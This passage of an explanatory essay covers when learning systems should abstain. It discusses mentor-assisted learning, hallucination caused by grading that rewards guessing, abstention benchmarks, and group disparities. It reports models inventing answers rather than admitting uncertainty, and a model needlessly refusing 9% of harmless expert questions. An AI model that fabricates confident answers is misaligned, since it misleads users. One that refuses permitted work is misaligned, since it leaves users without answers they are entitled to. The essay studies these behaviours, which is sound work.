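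*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor and colleagues worked, uses "knows what it knows" learning as a formal model of the problem. The talk acknowledges that this works only for very simple hypothesis classes, and only if the class contains the true rule, but "realistically, the actual universe won't be in your hypothesis class."

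### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Most online learning theory allows a learner to make any number of mistakes, as long as the average loss they cause per round goes to zero. That guarantee is inadequate if a single mistake can be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor instead of acting on its own.

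In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows the right action (or at least the mentor's own action) and the learner takes it. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which the learner never observes. Multiplying these probabilities over all rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner's regret is

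(mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe).

Plaut and colleagues want the regret to go to zero as T grows and the learner to ask in a shrinking fraction of rounds.

Without further assumptions this is impossible. The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections and an average risk of 1 in 40,000 from the wrong action, a learner that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess there. It would average about 11 catastrophes if it could continue after each one, so its chance of avoiding them all is roughly 1 in 77,000, compared with 100% for the mentor.

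The positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense. A class is learnable if it has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are random enough that an adversary cannot choose them exactly. The second assumption, local generalisation, is that what the mentor did for a similar input is nearly as safe for the current one. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

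The algorithm keeps a weight for each of many candidate policies and lowers the weights of those whose actions differ from the mentor's. In each round, it usually picks a policy at random according to these weights. It then queries the mentor if the current input is far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the same action as this policy. It also queries the mentor at random now and then to keep the weights accurate. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance rule keeps the harm from each one small because the learner acts alone only when the mentor has chosen the same action for a nearby input.

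For inputs with n coordinates, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithms and factors that depend on the class and the inputs. With those factors left out, the bounds for a million rounds are:

| Coordinates n | Regret | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 250,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

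With 10 coordinates, the bound on regret reaches 1% only after 10^42 rounds. The theorem shows that asking for help can in principle avoid catastrophe, but its rates are far too slow for inputs such as images.

The learner's safety also depends on the mentor, since the learner becomes nearly as safe as the mentor but no safer. Local generalisation cannot be dropped either. Without it, any mistake might be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner that rarely asks for help cannot avoid every mistake.

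### Why language models guess

Language models can abstain by answering "I don't know", but they often make up an answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote both this paper and the 2009 one on reliable learning. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

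They trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and one mention is rarely enough. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements.

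The remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is the scoring rule that Jiang later analysed, which lowers the score for a wrong answer from 0 to −t/(1 − t). If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is above t, so abstaining is best below the threshold.

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (right or wrong) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
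|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

(The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 60 answers and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60. The first model still scores 60 under the rule, but the second drops to 40 at t = 0.5 and to −20 at t = 0.75.

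Several national exams already penalise wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that each question should state the confidence threshold for answering, because otherwise a model that abstains often and one that rarely does can each be best under a different penalty. It also recommends changing how mainstream benchmarks are scored, because a separate test for made-up answers has little influence if the tests developers care about most still reward guessing.

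The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that guessing earns a higher expected score than abstaining. How much the grading causes models to guess is an empirical question.

### Testing models on unanswerable questions

Some evidence comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, who tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The questions come from 20 datasets and fall into six groups:

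- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer is a matter of opinion
- the background lacks a necessary fact
- the user's intention is unclear

To make unanswerable mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in existing problems. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Pointing out the missing information counted as abstaining. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

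Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. They often made up facts that were missing from the question. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

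This fits the argument about grading. Reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers, where only a correct answer earns a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models, Tülu 3, at each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages and fell in the stage that used such rewards. This suggests that the rewards contributed to the drop, but the researchers did not test whether training a model with rewards for abstaining would prevent it.

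The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt before a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, the errors come partly from the decision to answer, not only from missing knowledge. A system prompt that described when to abstain also raised recall, with little increase in needless abstentions.

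### What the newest models do

The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures from a benchmark of difficult factual questions designed to penalise wrong guesses. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule above with t = 0.5.

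When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. During 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* rose to 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The company reports that the top score was 44 when it had added GPT-6 Astra, and that Claude Fable 5.2 has since raised it to 67.

Subtracting the index from the percentage of correct answers gives the percentage of wrong ones. The last column contains abstentions and partly correct answers.

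| Model, at its highest setting | Index | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Errors fell by two thirds from the first row to the last, mostly because the models answered more questions correctly. When Claude Fable 5.2 does not answer a question correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining.

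Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, unreleased when Voss wrote about it in mid-November, is much more cautious. It answers wrongly on 4.2% of the questions it does not get right. Voss reports that this hallucination rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. Since Gemini 4 Carbon gets at least 45% right, it is wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions.

A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, since a model can get one by declining to answer almost every question. In the ranking with GPT-6 Astra at the top, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

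Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. At t = 0.9, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 · 12 = −29, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 45 − 9 · 2.3, or about 24. A model told about the heavier penalty might abstain more, which is a reason to state the threshold in the question.

These questions all have known answers. A model that abstains when it cannot recall a fact may still answer a question about a dog's medicine that leaves out the dog's weight.

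### Needless refusals and missing fallbacks

One objection to abstention is that it makes systems less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 93% when an older model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but only 56% when refusals counted as failures. These refusals came from Anthropic's rules against misuse, not from uncertainty, but in either case a user with a harmless question doesn't get an answer.

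The example also supports abstaining. Because the refusals were visible, the testers could automatically pass those questions to another model, which they could not have done with wrong answers. Needless abstention is still a problem, and averages can hide it. The refusals lowered the model's overall score across many tests only from 75.1% to 74.9%, because they were concentrated in a few subjects.

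Abstention also requires a safe fallback. A self-driving car that hands control back at high speed may give its driver too little time to react. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. This advice is consistent, but companies under competitive pressure may not follow it.

Even where a human can step in, there may be too many abstentions to handle. A service that receives a million questions a day and abstains on 9% of them would need 90,000 human answers a day. The human also has to do better than the system on the inputs that are hardest for it. If the recorded data do not determine the label, a second look at the same data will not help. A doctor can help with an inconclusive scan by examining the patient or ordering another test, which adds information the classifier did not have.

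### Uneven abstention and confident errors

Abstention can help some groups of people much more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary neural networks on five datasets of images and text, and made them abstain whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets. But accuracy for the group where it was lowest improved less than for the others, and sometimes fell.

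On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the network abstained more.

Abstaining can lower a network's accuracy in a group when its most confident answers there are its least accurate. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 people in a group right, but only 20 of the 50 on whom it is most confident. If it abstains on the other 50, its accuracy on the answers it gives in this group falls from 60% to 40%.

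Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained to find the fluid on chest X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, and they most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they trained networks to perform about equally well on every group without abstention, allowing the networks to abstain improved performance on all groups. This training requires a group label for each training example, and such labels are not always available.

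The guarantees in learning theory do not prevent the problem either, because ε limits the error over the whole distribution. With ε at 1%, a group that makes up 2% of the inputs could still receive wrong answers half the time.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar failure. MIRI's talk describes an image that a network correctly labelled a panda with 57% confidence, then labelled a gibbon with 99% confidence after a tiny change to the image. A rule to abstain below 90% confidence would have withheld the correct label and output the wrong one.

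The best reply is that when a model makes confident errors, confidence is the wrong signal for deciding when to abstain. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues instead uses an input's distance from those the mentor has already seen, and PQ learning compares the test inputs with the training data. Both have guarantees that a confidence threshold lacks, but only under assumptions that nobody can verify for a large neural network. For such networks, confident errors remain the most serious weakness of abstention as a safety measure.

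### How far the theorems apply

The separations between reliable and agnostic learning compare worst-case running times for simple classes such as majorities, parities and halfspaces, which is a much narrower subject than the safety of language models. Developers train neural networks on particular data with methods that have no such worst-case guarantees. A language model also chooses among a huge number of possible responses instead of two labels.

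The theorems show that declining to answer can make a hard learning task feasible, but they do not imply that a language model can learn to abstain efficiently or that it will abstain when it should. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives an extreme example, outside classification, where abstaining is easier than answering. If a user asks for the decryption of a securely encrypted message, no efficient system can give the right answer, but every system can say "I don't know".

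The experiments above do not test whether abstention reduces the computation needed to train neural networks. Jones and colleagues added a confidence threshold to networks that had already learned to answer everything, so abstention saved no training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested finished models and changed their behaviour with a system prompt, which required no training. The closest theoretical result is Zhu's extension of label savings to neural networks, but it measures labels, not computing time. A direct test would train two networks on the same data, one that may abstain and one that must always answer, and measure how much computation each needs to reach its own target.
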